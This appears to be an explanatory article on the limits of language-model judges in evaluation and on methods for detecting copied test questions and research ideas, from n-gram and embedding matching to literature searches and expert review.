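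In tests on the question-answering benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, the possible saving with yes/no verdicts was almost always below a factor of two, and often well below. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the saving slightly. Larger savings are possible when work is much easier to check than to do, which may be true of some criteria for trick questions, such as whether the arithmetic is simple.

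A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose 95% of items are valid and the judge passes a random 95% without reading them. It agrees with the true labels 90.5% of the time and its pass rate is exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which items are valid, so the saving is zero. High agreement doesn't rule out bias either, since a judge with 90% agreement can still have a pass rate that is 10 points too high or too low.

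For the trick-question panel, all three rows of the table of possible true rates give a factor between 1.4 and 1.5. So even if the panel graded an unlimited number of new items, 100 human labels would be worth at most about 150.

### Figures calculated from the verdicts

A judge's errors also affect any figure calculated from its verdicts, such as the gain from a second attempt. A judge with a specificity of 90% passes 10% of the items from a model that never writes a valid one. If the model replaces the failed items once, the judge passes 10% of the replacements too, and the model's score rises from 10% to 19%.

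The judge's errors can also distort the measured rate at which models repeat a fault. In the trick-question study, failed retries repeated the original fault about 11 percentage points more often than they would with shuffled labels. Random labeling errors would shrink this excess, but systematic ones can enlarge it.

Suppose some models have a harmless habit, such as setting every puzzle in a bakery, and the judges mistake it for a sign of copying. They reject both the first item and its replacement as copies because both are set in a bakery. As an extreme case, suppose half of all pairs are like this, so the faults in those pairs always match. In the other half, suppose copying and excessive complexity are equally common and unrelated between attempts, so the faults match in half of those pairs. The overall repeat rate is then 75%. Since 75% of all faults are "copies" and 25% are "too complex",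 shuffling the faults gives a repeat rate of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. The 12.5-point excess comes from the judges' mistake, not from models repeating a real fault.

Nobody has shown that this happened in the study. Testing for it would require human labels for both the original item and its replacement. Comparing the repeat rate in those pairs with the judges' figure would show how much of the excess remains.

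### Correcting individual verdicts

Correcting a pass rate does not show which verdicts were wrong. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, which adjusts the judge's confidence in each pairwise comparison. The judge outputs its confidence that the first answer is better, for example 80%. CaLLM uses comparisons with human labels to look for groups in which this confidence doesn't match how often people preferred the first answer, such as pairs where one answer is much longer. It then corrects the confidence for many such groups at once, and the evaluator doesn't have to name them in advance.

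On five datasets, with the open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, the median reduction in error was about 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, because some corrections changed which answer won. Telling the method which groups to check reduced the errors further.

Correcting a known bias can also help more than collecting extra verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a Llama judge to find the best few candidates with a limited number of comparisons. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly without correcting the judge's bias raised the share of top candidates found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

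CaLLM needs many labels to work well. The remaining position error was 2.8% on PKU, with 73,900 comparisons, but 13.4% on MT-Bench, with 709. CaLLM's guarantees are also weaker for rare groups. So far it handles only pairwise choices, so it can't correct pass-or-fail verdicts on new test questions.

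## Matching new items against a bank of known ones

Before running a plagiarism screen, the evaluator has to decide how closely a new item may resemble an entry in the item bank.

### What counts as a copy

Suppose the bank contains the bat-and-ball question in these words:

> A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat is $1.00 pricier than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

A new item can resemble it at five levels.

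| Level | New item | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | A BAT and a ball cost $1.10 together; the bat is $1.00 pricier than the ball. How much does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Paraphrase | Someone pays $1.10 for a ball and a bat. If the bat's price is a dollar higher than that of the ball, what is the price of the ball? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Changed names and numbers | A kettle and a mug cost $2.30 together. The kettle is $2.00 pricier than the mug. How much does the mug cost? | 30 cents | 15 cents |
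| Same problem, new story | Over a weekend, a hiker covered 22 miles. On Sunday she walked 20 miles farther than on Saturday. How far did she walk on Saturday? | 2 miles | 1 mile |
| Same topic only | A shop sells a bat for $20 and a ball for $5. It raises the price of the bat by 10%, then cuts the new price by 10%. How much does the bat cost now? | $20 | $19.80 |

The kettle and hiker questions are structural copies because they change only the surface details and keep the same problem and solution. The shop question mentions bats, balls and prices, but it is a different problem with a different trap.

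How similar a new item can be to a known one depends on what the items are for. A teacher writing a second version of a quiz may want the kettle question. A psychologist whose subjects all know the bat-and-ball puzzle would reject it, and probably the hiker question too, since anyone who remembers how the old puzzle works can solve it the same way. In the trick-question study, any "superficial variation" on a test item was marked down. The kettle question clearly fits that description, but two judges could disagree about the hiker question.

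People disagree even about plain rewording. For *PlagBench*, Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of machine-written copies of scientific abstracts, short stories and news items, and had three people check a sample. All three agreed on 87% of the labels for texts that were not plagiarised, but on only 52% of the labels for paraphrases. Defining each level and giving an example, as the table above does, gives reviewers a firmer standard to apply.

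Most research on plagiarism concerns prose, where the levels of copying are different. *Proposal and study of statistical features for string similarity computation and classification* (2026) uses Clough and Stevenson's collection, in which people answered questions by copying a Wikipedia article, revising it lightly, revising it heavily, or working from other study materials. None of those levels corresponds to the kettle or the hiker. Results from prose are therefore good evidence about copied and paraphrased items, but weak evidence about structural copies.

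The next table shows how the main methods handle the five new items. The exact-match, word-sequence and formula results follow from the texts. The other two columns show expected results, and the actual results would vary with the model.

| New item | Exact match | Three-word sequences shared, out of 20 | Embeddings | Judge shown the bank entry | Solution formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | Caught | 20 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
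| Paraphrase | Missed | 0 | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught |
| Kettle | Missed | 3 | Depends on the threshold | Probably caught | Caught |
| Hiker | Missed | 0 | Probably missed | Depends on the rubric | Caught |
| Shop | Passed | 3 | May be wrongly flagged | Probably passed | Passed |

### Exact matches and shared words

For a normalised exact match, a program converts both texts to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the results are identical. This takes almost no time even with a very large bank, and it hardly ever flags an item wrongly. But it misses a copied item if even one word has been changed.

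Matching word sequences allows for small changes in wording. The program splits each normalised text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and counts how many of the known item's sequences also occur in the new item. The bat-and-ball question has 22 words and so 20 sequences, from "a bat and" to "the ball cost".

The kettle question changes only 7 of the 22 words, but each change breaks up to three sequences. Only "pricier than the", "how much does" and "much does the" remain, 3 of 20, or 15%. The shop question also shares three sequences: "and a ball", "how much does" and "much does the". Any threshold low enough to catch the structural copy would therefore flag the new problem too.

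The program can find more matches if it replaces every noun with one placeholder and every number with another. The kettle question then matches on all 20 sequences and the shop question on 5. The hiker question still goes undetected because its sentences are built differently.

High overlap can also be misleading. Deleting "pricier than the ball" from the bat-and-ball question removes the trap and makes 10 cents the right answer, but the shortened question still shares 14 of the 20 sequences with the original.

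Automatic rewording can easily defeat this kind of matching. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran documents through paraphrasing tools and then submitted them to PlagScan, a commercial text-matching program. On average, PlagScan reported 1% matching text for one tool, and 3% and 19% for two settings of another. But on passages from Wikipedia, a rival program, Turnitin, reported 100% matching text in almost all cases.

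A low score therefore does not prove that an item is original. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) shows the same for software. AI coding agents were given the original code of existing projects and rewrote it, and 42 of the 54 rewrites scored below 25% similarity to the original. Of these, 22 scored 10.5% or less, a level that also occurred between rewrites of entirely different projects.

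### Embeddings and thresholds

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

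To screen a new item, a program computes its similarity to every entry in the bank and flags the item if the highest similarity reaches a threshold. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* for a benchmark of 899 questions from 261 specialist fields. They rejected any candidate question whose cosine similarity to a question already in the pool was 0.8 or more.

That threshold can't serve as a general standard, because embedding models spread their scores differently. Su, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method*, counted two sentences as a match if they scored above 0.35 with one embedding model and above 0.50 with another, choosing both values on training data. An evaluator can do the same by labelling some pairs of items as copies or non-copies and finding the threshold that best separates the two groups. The pairs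 should include new problems on old topics, like the shop question, since those are the most likely to cause false alarms.

Su and colleagues took part in PAN 2025, one of a long series of public plagiarism detection competitions. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the task. Three language models paraphrased paragraphs from one scientific paper, and the organisers put the results into another. Each system then had to mark the copied passages and find their sources. The organisers also ran the systems on older PAN data.

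The next table gives three systems' recall (copied passages found) and precision (detections that were correct).

| System | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (Linq) | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Embeddings (E5, one team's entry) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

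On the 2025 data, the Linq embeddings found most of the paraphrased passages, while matching shared word sequences found almost none. But more than half of what Linq flagged was wrong, and its recall halved on the older data, partly because the program compared whole paragraphs and the older copies didn't follow paragraph boundaries. The E5 system compared sentences and did far worse. Both systems used thresholds tuned on the 2025 training data, so a threshold that works for one kind of copying may fail for another.

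*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare new mathematics questions with a bank of 4,555 questions from national and practice exams. Two language models wrote the new questions for Vietnam's final school year. The paper defined a question's novelty as 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any question in the bank. Mean novelty was 0.813 for one model and 0.787 for the other.

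A mean novelty score is a poor test for copying. Each model produced 47 questions that passed the automatic checks. If one were an exact copy with a novelty of 0 and the other 46 averaged 0.83, the mean would still be 0.81. The lowest scores, and the bank entries those questions matched, are the most useful for finding copies. The means also imply that the questions' similarity to their closest known question averaged only about 0.2, which is surprisingly low for questions on the same curriculum. This may reflect how the embedding model handles mathematical notation more than how original the questions are.

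Nguyen and colleagues treat novelty only as a diagnostic. They warn that embeddings can miss a question that keeps a known question's story and method but changes the numbers. This is a little surprising for word problems, because almost identical wording normally produces almost identical vectors. It is more plausible for questions made up mainly of formulas, where changing the numbers changes much of the text.

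In a blind review, teachers accepted about 56% of the questions as ready for use. They scored correctness, fit with the curriculum, difficulty and clarity, but not originality, so their review doesn't show how many questions were copies.

### Heavily rewritten text

Embeddings have trouble telling a rewritten copy from an independent text on the same subject. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, tried a different approach, which measures how much a suspected source helps a language model predict the new text. The model computes the probability of each word or piece of a word twice, once with the source in its prompt and once without it:

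gain = log(probability with the source) − log(probability without it)

If the source raises a word's probability from 1% to 20%, the gain is log 20, or about 3 with natural logarithms. The program averages the gains over the whole text, or over just the words with the largest gains, and flags the text if the average is above a threshold.

Guo and colleagues tested this on 6,791 pairs of papers from PAN 2025, and the next table compares it with other methods.

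| Method | Copies found | Other pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain, averaged over the text | 97% | 20% |
| Shared character sequences | 96% | 39% |
| Embeddings (Linq) | 95% | 66% |
| BM25 (shared words, weighted by rarity) | 95% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 100% | almost 100% |

The new method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.94. This score makes the method look better than it is, because 70% of the pairs were copies and a program that flagged every pair would score 0.83. If only 5% of the items in a batch were copies, a screen with the same error rates would be wrong on four of every five items it flagged.

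Character sequences did much better in Guo and colleagues' study than word sequences did in the PAN competition, but the tasks were different. Guo and colleagues asked only whether a paper contained copied material, which a few unchanged phrases can reveal, while the competition required systems to find each copied passage.

The researchers also collected pairs of news articles about the same event and assumed that neither article copied the other. BM25 flagged 71% of the 1,600 test pairs, and two measures based on four-word sequences flagged 30% and 32%. The best version of the prediction method, which applied a separate classifier to the distribution of the gains, flagged only two pairs (0.125%). The F1 of 0.94 came from a different version, which used the simple average and flagged 63% of the news pairs.

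The method is also likely to work poorly on short trick questions. The bat-and-ball question, for example, appears so often in training data that language models can predict its wording without the source. Putting the source in the prompt would then barely improve the prediction, and an exact copy of a famous item might get a low score. Exact matching would catch that copy, so the simple checks are worth running as well.

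### A judge that sees the known items

A judge can compare more than the wording of two items, and it can explain its verdict. Lee and colleagues gave five language models 810 pairs of texts from PlagBench and asked them whether the second text in each pair was original or was a verbatim copy, a paraphrase or a summary of the first. The texts that counted as original were hard to classify because a model had written them from the first two sentences of the source and two of its keywords.

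GPT-4 Turbo correctly labelled 99% of the verbatim copies and 94% of the paraphrases, but only 16% of the summaries. It labelled most of the other summaries as paraphrases, so a screen would still have flagged them. It wrongly labelled about 10% of the original texts as copies, compared with 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, GPT-3.5 found only about 30% of the plagiarised texts.

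These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the weak results from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B show that a cheap model can be useless as a judge for this task, and that the prompt can determine which way it errs.

Two commercial plagiarism checkers, GPTZero and Prepostseo, found only 37% and 52% of the verbatim copies. Comparing them with the judges is unfair because the judges were given the source, while the checkers search the internet and may never have found it.

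For test questions, the prompt can require the judge to name the closest bank entry, write out the solution to both items, and choose one of the five levels. A program can then check that the named entry exists. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for assessing the novelty of research papers, uses a similar safeguard. A language model picks out overlapping passages of at least 30 words, and a program confirms that each passage occurs in both papers. A person then interprets the result, since an overlap may be innocent, for example when one paper is an extended version of the other by the same authors. A screen for short items would need a lower minimum, because the bat-and-ball question has only 22 words.

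### When the bank outgrows the prompt

The list of known test items in the trick-question study was short enough to include in every judge's prompt. A larger bank would make the prompts much longer. If each entry takes 100 tokens, a bank the size of VeriMath's adds about 456,000 tokens to every call, or about 456 million to screen 1,000 new items. A judge may also miss one relevant entry among thousands.

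The usual solution is to retrieve the nearest entries with a method that takes less compute and show the judge only those. Ten entries take about 1,000 tokens per new item. If retrieval leaves out the source, even a perfect judge will miss the copy.

PAN 2026 provides figures for this step. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains that the previous year's task was unrealistic because it placed copied paragraphs in an otherwise genuine paper. This time, language models wrote whole papers by merging two to four real ones. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the systems found the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of about 100,000. The last row of the table comes from tests that Guo and colleagues later ran on the same papers.

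| Retrieval method | Sources in the top 10 | Sources in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole papers | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Linq embeddings, whole papers | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| BM25 and embeddings, one sentence at a time (winning team) | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| Linq embeddings, one sentence at a time | 84.4% | 95.0% |

BM25 left 42% of the sources out of its top ten matches and 22% out of its top 100, so a judge shown only those matches would never see them. Searching with one sentence at a time mattered more than choosing between BM25 and embeddings. It nearly doubled the share of sources that Linq ranked in the top ten.

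BM25 worked well on whole papers because technical terms often survive paraphrasing. The organisers had also selected papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. On a second set that was not selected this way, BM25 ranked 73.4% of sources in the top 100, and Linq ranked 78.9%.

Trick questions are harder for both methods because they are short and use everyday words. A search for the hiker question would probably return other questions about walking and distances, with the bat-and-ball question far down the list. One remedy is to store a short description of how to solve each bank entry, such as "split a total into two parts that differ by a known amount", search those descriptions as well as the questions, and combine the results.

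Matching items by the numbers they contain works poorly. The PAN organisers tried it on the theory that language models rarely alter numbers when they paraphrase, but it ranked only 17% of sources in the top ten. It would do worse on test questions, because numbers are among the first things someone copying a question changes.

### Comparing solutions

For items with arithmetic, a program can compare the solutions directly:

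1. A language model or a person writes the solution to each item as a formula, with letters in place of the numbers. For the bat and the ball, it is (total − difference) / 2.
2. The program puts the same test values into both formulas, trying the inputs in every order.
3. If the results agree for several sets of values, the program flags the pair.

With a total of 10 and a difference of 4, the bat-and-ball, kettle and hiker formulas all give 3. The shop question needs a price and two percentages, so its formula doesn't match. Using test values also works when people write the same solution in different ways, for example as one equation or two.

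The method fails if the formula is wrong, and it can't handle riddles whose trap lies in the wording. It also treats items with the same formula as copies, even when people respond to them differently. Frederick's banana-and-bagel question has the same formula as the bat-and-ball question, but far more people solved it. In a bank of school exams, almost every routine question shares its formula with an older one. A match is therefore a reason to compare the two items, but whether to reject the new one depends on how the evaluator defines a copy.

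Jin and colleagues developed a looser version that doesn't depend on arithmetic. A language model describes each question by four features: the method it requires, the main principle, the type of answer and any important constraints. A statistical model then uses these features, measures of textual similarity and whether both questions come from the same source to estimate the risk that a pair are near-duplicates. No pair in the final selection may exceed a set risk limit.

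On these features, the hiker question would resemble the one about the bat and the ball in method and principle but differ in the type of answer. The weak point is the small amount of training data. Experts labelled about 60 to 80 pairs in a typical field, so if a tenth were near-duplicates, the model had only six to eight examples of them to learn from.

### Human review

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that teachers look at the known questions nearest to each new one, compare solution templates, and personally review any new question whose solution is close to an old one. Teachers can then compare the questions side by side and don't have to recognise a copy from memory.

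The review is manageable if the automatic steps come first. With 100 new items and five neighbours each, a reviewer has 500 pairs to read, which takes a little over four hours at half a minute per pair. The reviewer can record the closest entry and the level of copying instead of only a pass or fail, so that nobody has to reread the pairs if the evaluator later decides to allow new stories with old solutions.

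In educational testing, von Davier (2026) proposes in *The Computational Assessment Stack* that each item go through automatic checks of form and meaning, human review, a trial with test-takers and a statistical analysis of their answers before it enters the bank. Von Davier also recommends logging the model version, the checks and the final decision for every item. For a plagiarism screen, the log should also include the version of the bank, because an item that had no match in March may match an entry added in June.

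New items can also duplicate one another. A model that writes a batch of 1,000 questions may produce the same puzzle several times, and comparing the batch only with the existing bank would miss these repeats. The batch contains 499,500 pairs, which is too many for a judge to compare but easy to check with exact matching, word sequences or embeddings. A simple solution is to screen the items one at a time and add each accepted item to the bank before screening the next.

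## Looking for copies that the bank does not contain

Suppose an item bank contains only Frederick's three original questions, and a model submits this item:

> A snail sits at the bottom of a well 10 metres deep. Each day it climbs 3 metres, and each night it slips back 2 metres. On which day does it reach the top?

The snail gets out on the eighth day, when it starts at 7 metres and climbs the last 3. The tempting wrong answer is the tenth day, because the snail gains one metre a day overall. The item has a good trap and matches nothing in the bank, but it is a very old riddle, so passing a bank check does not show that an item is original.

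An evaluator can look further in three ways.

| Method | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a judge whether it knows the item | Famous items that occur often in training data | Misses rare and recent items, and may flag a mere resemblance |
| Search the web or the literature and compare the results | Anything the search engine covers, including recent work | Misses sources that describe the same thing in other words |
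| Ask experts | Sources with different terminology or in unlikely places | Takes a lot of time, and depends on what the experts look for |

### Asking a judge whether it knows the item

Weatherhead and colleagues relied on their judges' memory for riddles that were not on the list of test items. To justify this, they cited two studies of fact-checking by language models and one of how models memorise repeated text.

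Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had models generate large amounts of text and counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data reappeared word for word. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data reappeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model is therefore far more likely to have memorised a widely repeated puzzle such as the snail riddle than one from a single old newspaper column.

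The same study shows why memory fails for rare items. Kandpal and colleagues tested three statistical scores meant to tell memorised sequences from new ones. For sequences with many duplicates, the best score ranked a memorised sequence above a new one about 90% of the time. For sequences that occurred once, all three scores did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger ones reproduced more of their training data, so current models have probably memorised many more riddles. But no model can remember a riddle that first appeared after its training data was collected.

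Another limitation is that the study's scores came from the probabilities that models assigned to a text, whereas a judge is asked whether it knows the text. No model was asked that question in the study, so it does not show that a model will report what it has memorised.

The fact-checking studies are much weaker support. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 40 political headlines, half of them true. It correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called another 4 true headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other 13, often replying that it had no information about the event. In total it got 21 headlines right, while always answering "false" would have got 20 right. Recognising an existing riddle is more like confirming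 a true headline than rejecting a false one, since the model has to recall something that exists.

*In Generative AI We Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Bing Chat on 25 statements about much-discussed topics such as COVID-19 and climate change. Across three languages, ChatGPT correctly classified 72% of the prompts as true, false or borderline, and Bing Chat 67%. Fifteen of the 25 statements were false, so always answering "false" would have scored 60%.

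Both studies tested whether chatbots could judge if a claim was true, not whether they could recognise an existing text. A model can correctly reject the claim that vaccines contain microchips without having memorised an article about it, and a riddle is neither true nor false. The judges in the trick-question study were much newer than these chatbots and may well recognise most popular riddles, but the fact-checking studies are not evidence that they do.

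A judge can recognise a text without identifying its source. For example, o4-mini recognised the lily-pad riddle but did not identify it as an item from the test. When the task is to find existing riddles, this mistake determines the verdict, because only test items break the novelty rule.

A judge can also wrongly reject a new item because it seems familiar. If someone writes a puzzle about a snail in a well but gives it a completely different trap, the setting may remind the judge of the old riddle. Without the old text for comparison, the judge may miss the difference.

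Asking the judge to quote the known version and name its source lets someone search for the quoted words and compare the two items. However, the source may not exist. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) mentions earlier research in which language models without a search tool invented 78–90% of the papers they cited. Even if the named source can't be found, the item may still be a copy of something else.

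### Experts who look for a source

In their own study of research ideas, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in natural language processing to examine 50 research documents written by language models. They told the experts to assume that the documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents, all of them proposals on topics that the experts knew well. The other 14 were showcase examples from two earlier projects on automated research. The experts considered only papers that appeared before Claude's training cutoff.

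They scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check.

Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 with the source authors' confirmation. The total was 18 (36%) when claims whose source authors could not be reached were included.

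The emails mattered because experts told to find plagiarism may see too much of it. The published counts imply that source authors assessed 18 of the claims and lowered the scores of six below 4. Source authors may also be biased, since they gain credit by agreeing that someone copied them. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources, so Gupta and Pruthi regard their result as a likely lower bound. The experts saw no human-written proposals, so we don't know how many of those would have failed the same search.

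One of the showcase proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was to measure how certain a language model is of its answer by generating several answers, comparing them in pairs, building a graph from the comparisons and calculating a certainty score from the graph. Each step corresponded to a step in a 2023 paper, "Generating with Confidence", whose authors confirmed the match. The proposal had a "resonance graph" where the paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", so a search for shared phrases would probably have missed the match.

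Expert reviewers in an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues had read this proposal without noticing its source. They had no reason to suspect copying, and were scoring model-written and human-written proposals, in shuffled order, on how new, exciting and feasible each one was. They rated the model-written proposals as more novel than the human-written ones.

A reviewer can give an idea a high novelty score just because they have never come across it. An expert who searches for the idea's source and claims to have found it has to name a paper, which anyone can check. If the expert searches thoroughly and finds nothing, that is also more informative than a high rating.

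### When judges and experts rate novelty

Model judges can also give high novelty scores that experts disagree with. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (June 2026), Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria tested this on research questions, which are easier to assess than full proposals. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer science papers had set out to answer. They then gave six candidate models the earlier work behind each question and had them write five questions of their own.

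Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality and two other criteria. When they scored each question separately, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 2.79 for originality, compared with 2.03 for the question from the real paper.

In 50 cases, two experts also compared GPT-5.5's best question with the real one, without being told which was which. The table shows which question each person or model picked as less obvious.

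| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the real paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' preference is less striking because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single question. If a judge scored all six questions at random, with no ties, one of GPT-5.5's would come first five times out of six (83%). Gemini's 82% therefore does not show that it favours generated questions.

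The first expert's preference for the real questions is too strong to be luck, but the second expert's margin of 28 to 19 could be luck. The experts may also have recognised some of the real questions, since Sinhahajari and colleagues chose highly cited papers. Still, the experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and with the judges in only 22% to 40%, so the judges' scores are a poor substitute for the experts' opinions.

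The experts said that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. Gemini could detect this when the rubric included it as a criterion. It scored each question's dependence on a single source from 0 to 3, with lower scores for broader questions. The real questions averaged 0.47, and the six models' broadest questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55. Here too, a specific criterion may be more useful than a broad one like novelty.

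Preferring the real question does not prove that the generated one was copied, because a narrow question can still be new. The generated questions were rarely copies of the real ones. On a 0-to-4 overlap scale, where 1 means the same broad topic but a different question, the closest of each model's five questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.33. They could still have come from other papers, which the study did not search.

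The real questions, by contrast, all came from published sources, so a plagiarism screen with access to the literature would have flagged exactly the questions the experts considered less obvious.

### Automated literature searches

Some systems that generate research ideas have a literature check built in. The one behind Gupta and Pruthi's 36 new proposals works in three steps:

1. A language model writes queries for the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. It uses the results to write better queries, for up to ten rounds or until it has 100 papers.
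2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten closest.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially similar.

This check removes only about 1% of proposals. All the documents that the experts scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi told GPT-4o to rewrite 480 published papers as proposals and disguise the copying. They then tested two judges with different amounts of help. The table shows the share of copies each judge caught.

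| What the judge could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |

Relying on memory was by far the worst method. GPT-4o may have done better than Claude only because it had written the copies. The two judges were equally good when the source paper was in the prompt, so the main difficulty is finding the source. If a judge recognises 89% of copies once the search has found the source, Claude's search must have found it about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%.

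Two other tools did even worse, catching none of the copies in a sample of 36. They were Turnitin, a text-matching program, and OpenScholar, a research assistant that searches 45 million papers, partly with embeddings.

All 480 proposals were copies, so the test does not show how often each method would wrongly flag an original proposal. The copies were also easier to trace than most real cases because each had a single source. Both judges date from 2024, and newer models with better search tools would probably catch more.

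Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, tried to improve both the search and the comparison. Their system, the Idea Novelty Checker, searches with keywords and with the full text of the idea, and can add papers similar to any that inspired the idea. It uses embeddings to narrow the results to 100 papers. A language model then picks the ten that best match the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and field of application. A judge compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of those ten and explains why it is or isn't novel. The judge's prompt includes 15 examples that experts have labelled, with their reasons.

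The experts were two of the paper's authors. They first used three grades of novelty and drew on their general knowledge, with a kappa of 0.64. With two grades and instructions to consider only the papers provided, their kappa was 0.68. Four of the eight remaining disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper.

Shahid and colleagues report that their prompt's agreement with experts was about 13% higher than an existing system's, with a kappa of 0.59 rather than 0.52 on 32 test ideas. The new prompt got 26 ideas right and the old one 25, so the gain could easily be luck. Both prompts received the same ten papers, so the comparison tested the instructions and examples, not the search.

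They tested the search separately on 58 ideas that were not novel, 45 of them taken from published papers. The share that each version recognised as not novel varied enormously:

| How the system chose the ten papers | Recognised as not novel |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90% |
| Ranking by general relevance instead of by purpose, method and so on | 14% |
| Embeddings without a language model to rank the results | 10% |
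| Keyword search alone | 5% |

Careful ranking evidently matters, but the drop is surprisingly large given that the lists ranked by general relevance shared, on average, eight of their ten papers with the full system's lists. One missing paper can change the verdict if it is the source, but I wouldn't expect this to happen so often. None of the 58 ideas was novel, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

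Another reason for caution is that the same experts labelled both the examples and the test ideas, and most of the ideas came from a single generator. The definition of novelty is also lenient, because an old method counts as novel if applied to a new field. A screen for trick questions that followed this rule could accept the hiker version of the bat-and-ball question as new, since only the setting has changed.

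For trick questions, searching for the exact wording is only a start. An evaluator can also search for the setting ("riddle snail climbs well"), for the same problem with another animal or other numbers, and for a description of the solution. The judge should see the full text of each result, because a web page's title rarely explains how a puzzle works. If the evaluator keeps the queries, the date and the closest results, someone else can repeat or extend the search.

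### New proofs with old sources

In mathematics, even experts can need several rounds of searching to find an earlier source. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) documents such a search in detail. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An online database listed all of them as open, which roughly means that at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution and found none.

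Aletheia's own checks left 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Of the remaining 13, five pointed to solutions already in the literature. The other eight seemed new at first.

The team then searched the literature, consulted outside experts, circulated the solutions privately and posted them in public. The number of solutions they considered new fell from a peak of nine to four. Every reduction came from problems with the literature, not from mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues describe checking for earlier solutions and for the intended meaning of each problem as the longest and hardest part of the project. They still treat their classification as an upper limit on novelty.

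Some of the earlier sources were in unlikely places. Aletheia's answer to problem 397 was essentially the same as a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answered problem 1089, which is about the number of different distances between points. The paper's authors seemed not to know that Erdős had asked about it.

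The team also read Aletheia's reasoning logs to see whether it had copied these solutions. In the log for problem 1089, they found no reference to the 1981 paper but many to its sequel. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without acknowledging it. Reviewers can use a log to check which pages an agent opened, but not what the model had memorised.

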